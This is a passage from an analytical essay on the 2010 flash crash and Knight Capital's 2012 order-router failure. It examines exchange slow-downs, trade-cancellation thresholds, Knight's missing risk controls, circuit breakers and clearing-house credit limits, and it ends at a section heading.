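Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 400 shares when the NYSE is showing a bid for 500 at $38. The only bids elsewhere are for 200 shares at $37, 100 at $30, and a stub quote at one cent. In normal trading, the order goes to the NYSE and the seller gets $15,200. In a slow-down, the seller gets the two higher prices elsewhere for the first 300 shares, then sells the last 100 to the stub quote for $1 in total. The sale raises only $10,401, and the public price feed shows the share trading at a cent, which may trigger more stop-loss orders.

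Critics of the slow-downs made essentially this argument, and defenders replied that the delay brought in more buyers. Both effects could have occurred, because the delay helps sellers who wait and hurts those whose orders go elsewhere. But the orders most likely to end up at a stub quote were market orders, whose senders had asked to sell immediately.

The exchanges had commercial reasons to take sides, because the fully electronic ones were competing with the NYSE, which used both computers and human dealers. When regulators' advisers met that June, the NYSE's Joseph Mecane used part of his presentation to offer "clarifications" about its market model, according to minutes from CFTC and SEC (2010). He also said the NYSE had seen no evidence that automated trading or manipulation was a primary cause of the crash.

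The pattern of losses gives the critics only limited support. The slow-downs existed only on the NYSE itself, and almost all ETFs had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange with the same owner. The slow-downs therefore can't directly explain most of the falls of 60% or more. Procter & Gamble and Accenture did enter slow trading, but this proves little, because fast falls trigger slow-downs and the shares in the worst trouble would have entered them whether or not the mechanism was harmful. A better test would compare shares that just reached their trigger with similar ones that just missed it.

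### Self-help

Another exception to the trade-through rule let exchanges ignore NYSE Arca. If one exchange repeatedly fails to answer orders within a second, another can declare "self-help" and stop sending orders there. In the minutes before 2:40, Nasdaq and its smaller affiliate Nasdaq OMX BX declared self-help against Arca. Schapiro told the Senate that Arca denied having any systems problem that justified this.

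Some rule of this kind is necessary because a broken exchange that still displayed an attractive price could otherwise trap orders from the whole market. But when the rule is applied to an exchange that is working, or only a little slow, sellers elsewhere lose access to real buyers.

CFTC and SEC staff raised the possibility that reduced access to Arca hurt ETFs in particular, since Arca was their main exchange. This fits the losses better than the NYSE's slow-downs do, but there is reason to doubt that it mattered much. Only two exchanges had stopped sending orders to Arca, and brokers could still send them there directly. Bond ETFs also came through fairly well, although most of them were probably listed mainly on Arca too. Losing some access to Arca was evidently not enough to make a fund's price collapse, though it may have made things worse for funds that were already short of buyers.

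### The pauses inside trading firms

The most important safeguards in this part of the crash belonged to the trading firms. Many of the firms that normally supplied liquidity had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond a set limit, so that staff could find out what was happening before risking more money. The interviews behind the final report by CFTC and SEC staff describe what the staff at these firms then had to consider:

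- whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data;
- how much the firm had already lost, and how close it was to its position limits;
- whether the exchanges might cancel one side of its trades and leave it with an unwanted position;
- whether its computers could cope with the volume of orders.

Some also feared that a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. After weighing all this, some firms quoted worse prices or offered to trade smaller amounts, and many withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so their staff could keep up with only some of the shares.

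These decisions were reasonable for each firm. A dealer whose program keeps buying on a faulty price feed can lose a great deal of money in minutes, as Knight did two years later for a different reason. Schapiro accepted that the firms may have acted appropriately under the rules, since their risk models may have indicated that trading had become too dangerous.

If one dealer out of ten stops trading, the other nine can probably absorb the selling. But if all ten have set similar limits, a single sharp fall can make them all stop at once. Even if their limits differ, the first dealers to leave make the next fall steeper, which may push another dealer over its limit. The fall in futures and in the index had affected nearly every share at once, so many firms had the same reason to stop at the same time.

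A pause inside a firm also lacks the main advantage of a pause on an exchange, which is that it stops everyone from selling. The CME's stop logic halted all trading in the E-mini, but when a dealer's system paused, its bids disappeared while other people's sell orders kept coming. Some of the withdrawing firms even added to the selling. Many dealers that usually fill retail customers' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges during the crash, so more sell orders were arriving just as buyers were leaving.

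### How prices came back by 3:00 p.m.

By 3:00 p.m. the Dow was down 4.26% on the day, close to its 3.9% loss at 2:42, and most individual shares were trading at sensible prices again. No regulator or exchange had ordered a halt in the worst-hit shares. According to the final report by CFTC and SEC staff, normal trading resumed because buyers and sellers returned once the firms' staff had checked the data and their systems.

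Shares recovered more slowly than futures because there was much more to check. The E-mini is a single contract, but a dealer in shares may handle thousands of companies and funds, each with its own prices and positions. Staff also needed some confidence that the market had stopped falling before they restarted a system that had shut down to avoid losses, and the rebound in futures helped provide it. At 2:45, a price 10% below normal might have been the start of a larger fall. Once the index was back near its earlier level, and with no bad news about Accenture, a price of one cent was plainly a mistake.

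Some of the selling would also have stopped on its own, because a stop-loss order triggers only once and fewer market orders would have been left to hit the stub quotes after the most nervous investors had sold. Bargain hunters had an incentive to bid, though the risk that the exchanges would cancel their purchases reduced it. It is hard to say how much the slower selling or the bargain hunters mattered compared with the return of the dealers, but a dealer's bid of even $30 in Accenture would have kept sellers from reaching the stub quote.

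People therefore helped to contain this stage of the crash, though nobody was in charge. Staff at many separate firms each decided that it was safe to trade again, and together they restored the market. But their checks were also partly why the market had lacked buyers for several minutes. The firms' pauses probably hurt share prices more than any exchange rule did, but they may have spared some firms losses they couldn't afford. If several large dealers had kept buying and then failed, the damage could have lasted well beyond 3:00 p.m.

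The exchanges' safeguards contributed much less. The market-wide circuit breaker had no effect, and the only halt available at that hour might have made matters worse. The NYSE's slow-downs may have helped some shares and harmed others. Self-help was more likely to hurt than help if Arca was working properly. The common weakness was that each exchange or firm could withdraw from trading without stopping the sellers. The single-stock circuit breakers that the SEC approved in June were meant to fix this by pausing trading in a share for five minutes on every exchange at once.

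## What did cancelling trades achieve?

Share prices had mostly recovered by 3:00 p.m. on 6 May 2010, but the people who had sold at the bottom still had their losses. The exchanges decided which of those sales to cancel only after the market closed. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange also cancelled trades later in the day, after Knight's router had stopped sending orders. Cancellation therefore stopped neither episode, but it moved losses from some traders to others. The rules for cancelling trades became much stricter between the two dates.

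### How an exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges can void a completed trade if its price was "clearly erroneous". Nasdaq's rule covers trades "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", as Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012) quotes it. Each exchange decides about its own trades, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a similar rule for off-exchange trades. Buyers and sellers had up to three days to settle, so an exchange could usually cancel a trade before the money or shares changed hands.

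The test for a clearly erroneous trade is based on price, so a trader who mistakenly buys a thousand times too many shares at a normal price does not meet it.

In May 2010 the exchanges could normally cancel a trade only if its price was at least a minimum percentage away from a reference price, usually the last trade in that share on any exchange. The minimum was 10% for shares priced at $25 or less, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for those above $50. If the problem affected five or more securities, the minimum was 10% for all of them. The exchanges were free to choose a higher threshold. These details come from the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), the order that later removed most of that freedom.

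### The 60% threshold of 6 May 2010

The exchanges decided to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Schapiro told Congress that officials from all the share markets had agreed on the 60% figure as trading closed. Several options exchanges cancelled some of their own trades the next day.

Suppose a share last traded at $40 before 2:40. During the crash, one investor sells 100 shares at $16.40, 59% below that reference price, and another sells 100 shares at $15.60, 61% below it. The share then returns to $40. The sale at $16.40 stands, so the seller keeps $1,640 for shares now worth $4,000, and the $2,360 loss is the buyer's profit. The sale at $15.60 is cancelled, so the seller gets back shares worth $4,000 and the buyer makes no profit. The seller who got the worse price, by 80 cents a share, ends up $2,360 better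 off than the other seller.

The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades this way. Schapiro counted more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., so the exchanges cancelled roughly one in 850 of that hour's trades. Sources differ on how many securities were involved. Schapiro gave 286 on 11 May, staff slides by SEC (2010) gave 326 on 24 May, and the final report by CFTC and SEC staff gives "more than 300". Schapiro's lower figure was probably an early count, since she introduced it with "we understand" five days after the crash, when her staff were still collecting data.

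Of the 326 securities, 227 were exchange-traded funds. Only 12 were in the S&P 500 and none were in the Dow, so whoever sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 had to accept that price. The slides also show that 43% of the cancelled trades on which sellers had lost money were priced below five cents. Many of these must have been sales to stub quotes.

A lower threshold would have covered many more sellers. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, which would be roughly 1,100 of the 7,878 securities that SEC staff counted on US exchanges. If the exchanges had applied the 10% minimum, they would have had to cancel trades in more than three times as many securities. As it was, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

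Choosing the percentage also took time, and BATS, one of the exchanges, later told the SEC that this was the only cause of the delay in announcing the cancellations. Until the announcement, someone who had bought at half price did not know whether they owned the shares.

### Why Knight had to keep most of its trades

The SEC approved new rules in September 2010, at first as a pilot. They replaced the exchanges' choice of threshold with fixed numbers in most cases:

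| Securities affected | Threshold on 6 May 2010 | Threshold under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3%, 5% or 10% depending on price, or higher if the exchange chose | Same percentages, with some discretion left |
| 5 to 19 | 10%, or higher if the exchanges chose | 10% |
| 20 or more | 10%, or higher if the exchanges chose (they chose 60%) | 30% |

Trades that still went through just after a single-stock circuit breaker tripped had their own cancellation thresholds of 3% to 10%, measured from the price that triggered the breaker.

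The new rules also narrowed an exception for system failures. Exchanges had been able to cancel trades that fell short of the usual percentages in the event of a malfunction or "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances". The SEC removed the quoted phrase and limited the exception to failures of an exchange's own systems, so it no longer covered failures of a broker's software.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in about 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak's *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* also reports six and describes them as particularly volatile. Shares in Wizzard Software, a tiny company, made one of the day's most extreme moves, reaching $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

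With so many shares affected, the threshold was most likely 30%, though this is an inference from the rule, and the tighter circuit-breaker thresholds may have applied to some trades. A 30% threshold fits the outcome, since Wizzard had more than quadrupled, while Harley-Davidson, a much larger company, fell about 12%, a large move for a few minutes' trading but well short of 30%.

Knight asked for more of its trades to be cancelled to cut its losses, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Better Markets. Schapiro's remarks later that year support this second-hand account. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she told a securities industry meeting that the regulators had refused to go beyond the existing rules. She said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes and that the firm had to bear the cost itself.

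Knight would probably have been ruined under the old rules too. Those rules might have allowed the exchanges to set the threshold for cancelling trades at 10%, but the exchanges might also have chosen 60% again, and even a 10% threshold would have left most of the trades in place. Only 37 of Knight's 154 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight dominated the trading, and even in those, only the trades at the extreme prices would have qualified for cancellation.

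Knight's loss came from the number of trades it made. If a faulty program buys 100,000 shares as the price rises from $40 to $42, paying $41 on average, and the firm then sells them at $40, it loses $100,000, even though none of its purchases was more than 5% above the starting price. A rule that cancels trades at absurd prices can't undo this kind of loss unless its threshold is so low that it also catches ordinary trading.

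The 30% threshold means that a firm in Knight's position can get less relief for a larger malfunction than for a smaller one. The exchanges must cancel the trades if a program pushes ten stocks 15% away from their normal prices, but the trades stand if it does the same to 140. This makes some sense because when many stocks move together, the new prices are more likely to reflect real news, but that reasoning doesn't fit a single broker's software failure. In 2010, a fund industry group warned the SEC of a related problem: someone might deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more security to push an event over the limit and save trades that the exchanges would otherwise have cancelled.

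In June 2010, Knight's general counsel gave regulators a statement on the flash crash. The SEC cites it for reports that unclear cancellation rules had added to the confusion. But in July he wrote in favour of a "principles-based approach" over numerical thresholds, particularly for thinly traded shares. In 2012, a fixed threshold limited how much Knight could recover.

### Who should bear the cost of an absurd price?

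Themis Trading, a trading firm and critic of high-frequency traders, attacked the 60% threshold almost immediately. On its blog, the firm described an investor who owns a share worth about $20 and has a stop-loss order at that price. The order sells at $10, and the trade stands. Another trader buys the same share at $3 and resells it at $14, but the exchange cancels only the purchase. The share closes at $18. The trader has now sold a share they don't own and must buy one for $18, losing $4 instead of making $11.

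The trader in this example helps to end the crash by buying at $3, but loses money because the trade is cancelled. The next time prices collapse, such a trader may wait to bid until the exchanges have announced their threshold, when bids are no longer needed. Four firms, including Knight, told the SEC that cancellations could leave traders exposed in this way when they thought they were hedged. They wanted exchanges to adjust the prices of bad trades instead of cancelling them. If the exchange had raised the $3 purchase price to $12, for example, the seller would have received a more reasonable price and the buyer would still have made $2. But the exchanges would have had to choose a reasonable price for each of thousands of trades, and each choice would have affected how much the buyer and seller gained or lost.

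The usual defence of cancelling trades is that it protects ordinary investors from absurd prices. A retiree whose stop-loss order sells a $40 fund for a cent chose a poor type of order, but losing nearly the entire investment is far too harsh a penalty. The buyer has a weak claim to keep the shares. The SEC argued that exchanges should cancel a trade only if its price was so far from the market that both parties "should have been on notice" that it might not stand. A dealer who bought $40 shares through a one-cent placeholder quote had not intended to buy anything and had taken no deliberate risk.

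This defence works very well for the 43% of loss-making cancelled trades that were priced below five cents, but less well for somebody who deliberately bid $12 for a $40 share when almost nobody else was bidding. Many of the sales to stub quotes were also short sales, and the exchanges did not check which sellers deserved to be rescued.

The 60% threshold limited the damage to buyers' incentives, because anyone who bought a share at half price kept it. But people who sold at bad prices within the threshold were left with their losses. A 30% threshold would have protected more of these sellers, probably including those who sold Procter & Gamble near its low, but it would also have taken profits from more buyers. Any fixed threshold has this trade-off. Several firms urged the SEC to adopt a more fundamental alternative, which was to reject orders at absurd prices before they could trade, so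 that nobody would have to choose between the seller and the buyer afterwards.

Cancelling Knight's trades would have done little to protect ordinary investors, because Knight had made the mistake and its counterparties had generally traded at prices they had every reason to think were real. To spare Knight the loss, the exchanges would have had to reverse most of its 4 million executions, about 200 times as many trades as they cancelled in 2010. Many of the counterparties would already have resold what they bought or replaced what they sold. A broker that can get its money back after a software failure also has less reason to test its software.

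### Trading under the threat of cancellation

The fear of cancellation also affected trading during the crash, because firms weighed it among other risks before they resumed trading. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of academics and former regulators, concluded that traders were more uncertain during such events because nobody knew at what price trades would stand.

The threat of cancellation most deterred traders who planned to resell quickly. In Themis Trading's example, the trader gains $11 if the purchase stands and loses $4 if the exchange cancels it, so buying at $3 is worthwhile on average unless the chance of cancellation is above 73%. A trader who resells at $9 gains only $6 if the purchase stands and loses $9 if it doesn't, which lowers the break-even chance to 40%. In general, if *B* is the purchase price, *R* the resale price and *F* the price after the recovery,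 the break-even chance is (*R* − *B*)/(*F* − *B*). An investor who buys and holds the shares loses only the bargain if the exchange cancels the trade. The rule therefore discouraged the firms that normally supplied most of the liquidity, because they hold positions briefly.

The fear of cancellation can't explain the start of the fall, though. When many shares were affected, the exchanges could not normally cancel trades less than 10% from the reference price, so a dealer bidding 5% below it had little to fear. The risk began at around 10%, and anyone bidding below that could not know that the exchanges would set the threshold at 60%. This may partly explain why some shares had so few bids between a modest loss and one cent. It is unclear how much it explains, since the same firms were also worried about faulty data and mounting losses, and they had an interest in rules that would let them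 keep their trades.

By August 2012 traders could predict much better which trades the exchanges would cancel. CMS's *SEC* (2012) reproduces a statement from the week of Knight's loss in which Schapiro said that clear rules on cancellation had given the market certainty. The exchanges could still choose the reference price and the period under review in a large event, but a trader who sold to Knight a few percent above the normal price could be fairly sure of keeping Knight's money. That probably encouraged others to trade against the faulty orders, which would have kept prices closer to normal.

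## What stopped Knight's faulty order router?

Knight's order router traded for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 before people stopped it. No automatic control at the firm or the exchanges shut it down. Accounts differ on whether Knight's staff or the New York Stock Exchange cut it off, but both knew within minutes of the 9:30 a.m. opening that something was badly wrong.

### How one order became thousands

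The SEC's settled order against Knight, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), traces the fault to code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code ran a function called Power Peg, which sent out child orders to fill a customer's parent order. A counter added up the shares traded and ended the process once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program but did not retest Power Peg, so nobody discovered that the function would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

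In simplified form, the change looked like this:

```
Before 2005:
    filled = 0
    while filled < size of parent order:
        send a child order
        filled = filled + shares traded

After 2005:
    filled = 0
    while filled < size of parent order:
        send a child order
```

If a customer wants to buy 300 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each, the first version sends three and stops. The second keeps sending them because its count is still zero. On 1 August, Knight averaged about seven executions a second per parent order, and each execution was for roughly 100 shares. At that pace, the 300-share order would have bought 42,000 shares in the first minute and almost 1.9 million in 45 minutes. The customer would have received 300 shares, and Knight would have owned the rest. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete,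 but nothing passed that information to the router.

Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cites two unnamed people who said the old software had multiplied trades by a thousand. If so, the program would have stopped by itself once it had traded a thousand times the intended amount. The SEC's account implies that there was no such limit and that each order would have kept growing until somebody intervened.

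Power Peg did no harm for years because nothing activated it. Then, to prepare for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. To activate the new code, Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one missed the eighth server, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. On 1 August, flagged orders therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

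The loss happened only because several mistakes coincided. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to activate. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would probably never have run the old code. If the counter had worked, Power Peg would have filled each order once and stopped. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed "knuckleheads" in the technology department, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. That may be fair to whoever missed the server, but management decided whether anyone checked that person's work.

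### The unread warnings and the failed repair

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. As the router processed some customers' orders for early trading, an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight's staff, naming the router and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these e-mails before 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and anyone who recognised the name would have had time to investigate. Nobody used the e-mails after the market opened either, though they would have pointed directly to the cause.

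At the opening, senior staff saw on PMON, the screen Knight used to monitor its risk, that large positions were building up in the "33 Account". This account temporarily held several kinds of trades, including those that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order, such as Power Peg's surplus trades. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

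Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. They went through eight sets of software before they found it, according to Bloomberg News's sources. In one attempted repair, the team made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a natural thing to try, since the code was only days old and the trouble had started on its first day of use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. If Knight spread its orders evenly across the servers, the proportion of new flagged orders that went wrong rose from one in eight to all.

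Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have been safer, because it did not depend on a correct diagnosis. But it would also have interrupted the router's normal trading, which was at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Bernard Donefer, a professor at Baruch College, gave another reason for delay in Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). As a market maker, Knight had to keep offering to buy and sell, whereas other fast traders could stop. The article also mentions an exception for major errors, which this plainly was, so the duty might explain a delay of a few minutes but not one of 45.

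### Who cut the router off?

New York Stock Exchange officials and some Knight employees noticed the flood of orders soon after the opening and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012), a New York Times article published two days later. Other traders told the newspaper that they were baffled by the delay in stopping the program, because trading firms usually had a switch that could stop their programs at once. Knight had not explained the delay even to its own employees.

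The SEC's order refers only to the time when Knight "stopped sending the orders" and doesn't explain how that happened. A press report relayed by Slashdot, a technology news site, cites unnamed people familiar with the events who said exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about unusual price swings in dozens of stocks. Knight's traders and their supervisors reportedly had difficulty finding the source, and the exchange had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off".

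Both versions could be true. The exchange could refuse Knight's orders only on its own markets, and the router was sending them to more than one venue. On the day of the loss, Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak quoted a statement in which Knight described a problem with routing about 150 stocks to the NYSE. A block there might therefore have ended most of the trading and left Knight to stop the rest.

Another clue is the NYSE's trading volume that morning, which Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported minute by minute relative to the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above by the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. If one switch had turned off the whole router, volume should have dropped almost at once. The 17-minute decline suggests that people shut down servers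 or connections one after another, though other traders' reactions to the price swings may also have kept volume high.

The rise before 9:58 is consistent with the failed repair, but it doesn't prove when the repair took place. Trading is normally heaviest just after the opening, so even a constant stream of faulty orders would have grown relative to the average as ordinary trading slowed.

### The controls inside Knight

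Knight had several controls that might have ended the trading much sooner, and the SEC's order explains why none did.

| Control | What it did | Why it did not stop the router |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Caught errors before orders reached the router | The customers' orders were correct, and the error arose in the router |
| 9.5% price limit | Capped how far an order's price could be from the market | Did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 |
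| $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Set a maximum for the account's positions | Had no link to anything that could block orders |
| Position limits for some trading groups | Set maximums for those groups | Ignored orders that had not yet traded |
| PMON | Showed positions after trades | Gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | Stopped certain strategies of one trading group | Did not cover the router |

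Knight also had no capital threshold for the whole firm that would automatically block further orders.

The price limit would probably have made little difference even if it had applied. It was based on the best market price when the router received the customer's order, and the router could have kept buying and selling within 9.5% of that price. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half the volume, so the limit might never have blocked anything in many of the others.

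The exemption is also puzzling because the SEC says all 212 orders arrived before the opening, yet reports that the failed repair caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. Some of the early orders may still have been waiting to reach the router, or the SEC may have used one description for orders that arrived at different times.

An enforced position limit would have worked far better. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, long and short combined, which grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second, and probably within several seconds even at the slower pace of the first minutes. A limit that low might often have blocked legitimate trading, but at the average pace even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a minute and a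 half.

The simplest control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. In the 300-share example, it would have blocked the fourth child order without having to check whether the price was reasonable or how much capital the firm could risk.

Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real quotes on Monday morning. The firm changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Such a review might have revealed the gap in the router.

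### What the market access rule required

The SEC adopted the market access rule, formally Exchange Act Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Knight had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November. The main requirements were:

- controls that automatically block orders once a customer or the broker itself exceeds a preset credit or capital threshold;
- controls that block erroneous orders, including orders with an unreasonable price or size and apparent duplicates;
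- a written description of the controls and regular reviews of whether they work;
- a yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department and other staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that these satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake, but found that Knight had violated all four of these requirements.

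Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, which left brokers to decide what counted as "reasonably designed" controls. The lack of guidance might excuse a badly chosen threshold, but it is a much weaker excuse for having no firm-wide threshold that could block orders, because the rule specifically required one.

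The rule did not contain the loss at Knight because it relied on each broker to build its own controls and judge whether they were good enough. An exchange's circuit breaker avoids this weakness because it applies to every firm's orders.

### Why the circuit breakers halted so few shares

The single-stock circuit breakers were still in force on 1 August because the exchanges had extended the pilot before it expired. The NYSE applied on 19 July to continue it until February 2013, and the SEC let the extension take effect without the usual 30-day wait (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2012).

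Nasdaq's version of the rule, set out in Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012), operated only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m. The exchange that listed a share triggered the pause if the price moved far enough within any five-minute period:

| Type of security | Move that triggered a pause |
|---|---|
| Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indexes of large companies, and selected exchange-traded products | 10% |
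| Other shares priced at $1 or more | 30% |
| Other shares priced below $1 | 50% |

The NYSE's version was substantially similar. If it kept the same hours, the breakers were inactive for the first 15 of the 45 minutes that Knight's router malfunctioned, when the trouble was already obvious to people at the exchange.

The thresholds for smaller companies were deliberately wide. When the SEC approved them in 2011, it reasoned that these shares were more volatile and less liquid, according to Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2011). With a 10% threshold, ordinary trading might have caused many needless pauses. But with the wider thresholds, a faulty program could push a small company's shares up by a quarter in five minutes without triggering a pause.

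Even the 10% threshold could miss a large move if it was gradual. Suppose a program's buying pushes a $40 share up by 60 cents a minute. After five minutes the price is $43, a rise of 7.5%. After ten minutes it is $46, which is 15% above the starting price but only 7% above the price five minutes earlier. The breaker doesn't trip because the price never rises 10% within five minutes.

Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak named five stocks that paused that morning, while Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings* reported "at least six". China Cord Blood, one of the five, rose by more than 150%. The other four moved by 11% to 19%, so they were presumably subject to the 10% threshold. If six is the full count, the breakers paused about one in 26 of the stocks Knight was trading by mistake. At least 31 of the 37 stocks that moved by more than 10% while Knight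 dominated the trading did not pause. They may have had a higher threshold, moved before 9:45, or moved too gradually.

More sensitive breakers would have paused trading in more stocks, but they would not have fixed the router. Each pause applies to only one stock, so the faulty program keeps sending orders in the others and can resume in the paused stock when the pause ends. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the breakers also reacted only after a trade at or beyond the threshold. The later limit up-limit down rule was meant to correct this weakness.

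Staff at the NYSE also intervened in individual shares. Jason Weisberg, a trader on the exchange floor, told Financial Advisor that officials "put the brakes on" when prices began to jump and caught most of the problems very fast. This may well have kept some prices closer to normal, but Knight's positions kept growing, so the firm still had to be disconnected.

Schapiro's claim that the new measures had "helped to limit" the impact is therefore true only in a narrow sense. China Cord Blood might have risen further without a pause, and the halts gave other traders a chance to notice the problem. But the halts could have prevented only a very small part of Knight's trading. In the same statement, as CMS reproduces it, Schapiro noted that existing rules required brokers to check that their trading systems worked. She also asked her staff to speed up a proposal on the reliability of computer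 systems at exchanges and other trading venues, although this failure had begun at a broker.

### How much was human, automatic or luck?

People stopped the faulty trading, mainly by disconnecting the router, but they did so very late. Automatic controls contributed only a few pauses in individual shares. If Knight had disconnected the router when the exchange first called at 9:35, its positions would have been about $740 million at the average pace of trading, roughly a ninth of the final amount, and probably less because trading was slower at first. If nobody had acted for another 45 minutes, the positions could have doubled to more than $13 billion.

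Knight was unlucky that the missed server, the reused flag and the broken counter coincided, but lucky that the fault was very easy to see. It disturbed dozens of stocks at once while the exchange floor was fully staffed, and Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported that many traders there knew the orders were coming from Knight. If the same excess trading had been spread across thousands of heavily traded stocks, officials would have found it much harder to notice the problem or know whom to call.

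Knight was also fortunate that few orders were affected. Its router normally handled at least 1% of trades in US-listed shares, but only 212 customer orders activated Power Peg, on the first day of a new program. Each order produced an endless stream of trades, so the damage grew with the number of orders. With ten times as many orders, and enough willing traders on the other side, Knight could have built up the same positions in four and a half minutes, before the exchange made its first call.

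## Did Knight's limited capital cap its loss?

Knight was not a very large firm, but whether limited capital stopped its loss at about $460 million depends on which of three things "limited capital" means. An order limit blocks new orders once a firm has put a set amount of its capital at risk. Under a credit limit, a lender or clearing house refuses to let the firm take on more exposure. Equity is what the owners would have left after paying the firm's debts. It absorbs losses but doesn't block orders.

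The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide order limit that could stop its router. Any cap on the loss therefore had to come from other firms' credit limits or from Knight's equity.

### Could anyone else have cut off Knight's credit?

Many small brokers clear their trades through a larger firm, which is responsible for those trades and can cut the broker off. Knight cleared substantially all of its US share trades itself, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) for the quarter that ended a month before the failure. No clearing firm stood between its router and the clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC).

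NSCC handles trades after they have happened, so it could not refuse an order on an exchange. It also had an incomplete view of the day's trading, because some members practised "pre-netting", in which a firm that buys 500 shares from a customer and sells the same customer 400 reports only the difference of 100. In 2013 NSCC moved to ban this for trades reported on behalf of both sides, because it disrupted NSCC's monitoring of risks during the day, according to an SEC notice (2013).

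After the Knight loss, NSCC developed a tool called Limit Monitoring. A member sets a limit for each of its trading desks and gets an alert when the desk's exposure reaches 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of that limit. The SEC (2014) noted when it approved the tool that an alert does not block trading and that the member decides whether to respond. If NSCC was only starting to send alerts in 2014, it almost certainly could not have enforced a credit limit within 45 minutes in 2012.

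NSCC's alert tool probably wouldn't have helped Knight much. With a $1 billion limit, at that morning's average pace, Knight would have received the 50% alert after about three and a half minutes and the last one after about seven. But Knight's senior staff had already seen large positions building at the opening. They needed somebody to disconnect the router, and NSCC left that to its members. NSCC (2024) still described any response to an alert as the member's responsibility.

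NSCC also had little money at stake during those 45 minutes. Until it changed its rules, NSCC guaranteed a trade only from midnight one day after the trade, according to a later SEC notice. If that rule already applied in 2012, NSCC guaranteed none of the router's trades while the router was running.

The people who traded with Knight had no reason to cut it off either. A seller dealing directly with a buyer would want to know whether the buyer could pay for $3.5 billion of shares, but a seller on an exchange relies on the clearing house for payment. Knight also had three business days to pay. It had $364.8 million in cash at the end of June and bought roughly ten times that amount in shares before payment was due.

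Knight's lenders could have imposed a limit, but much more slowly. Knight depended on funding it had to renew daily, so lenders could withdraw overnight. The possibility of withdrawal mattered a great deal for the rest of the week but had no effect on the router.

### Why a nearly balanced book lost so much

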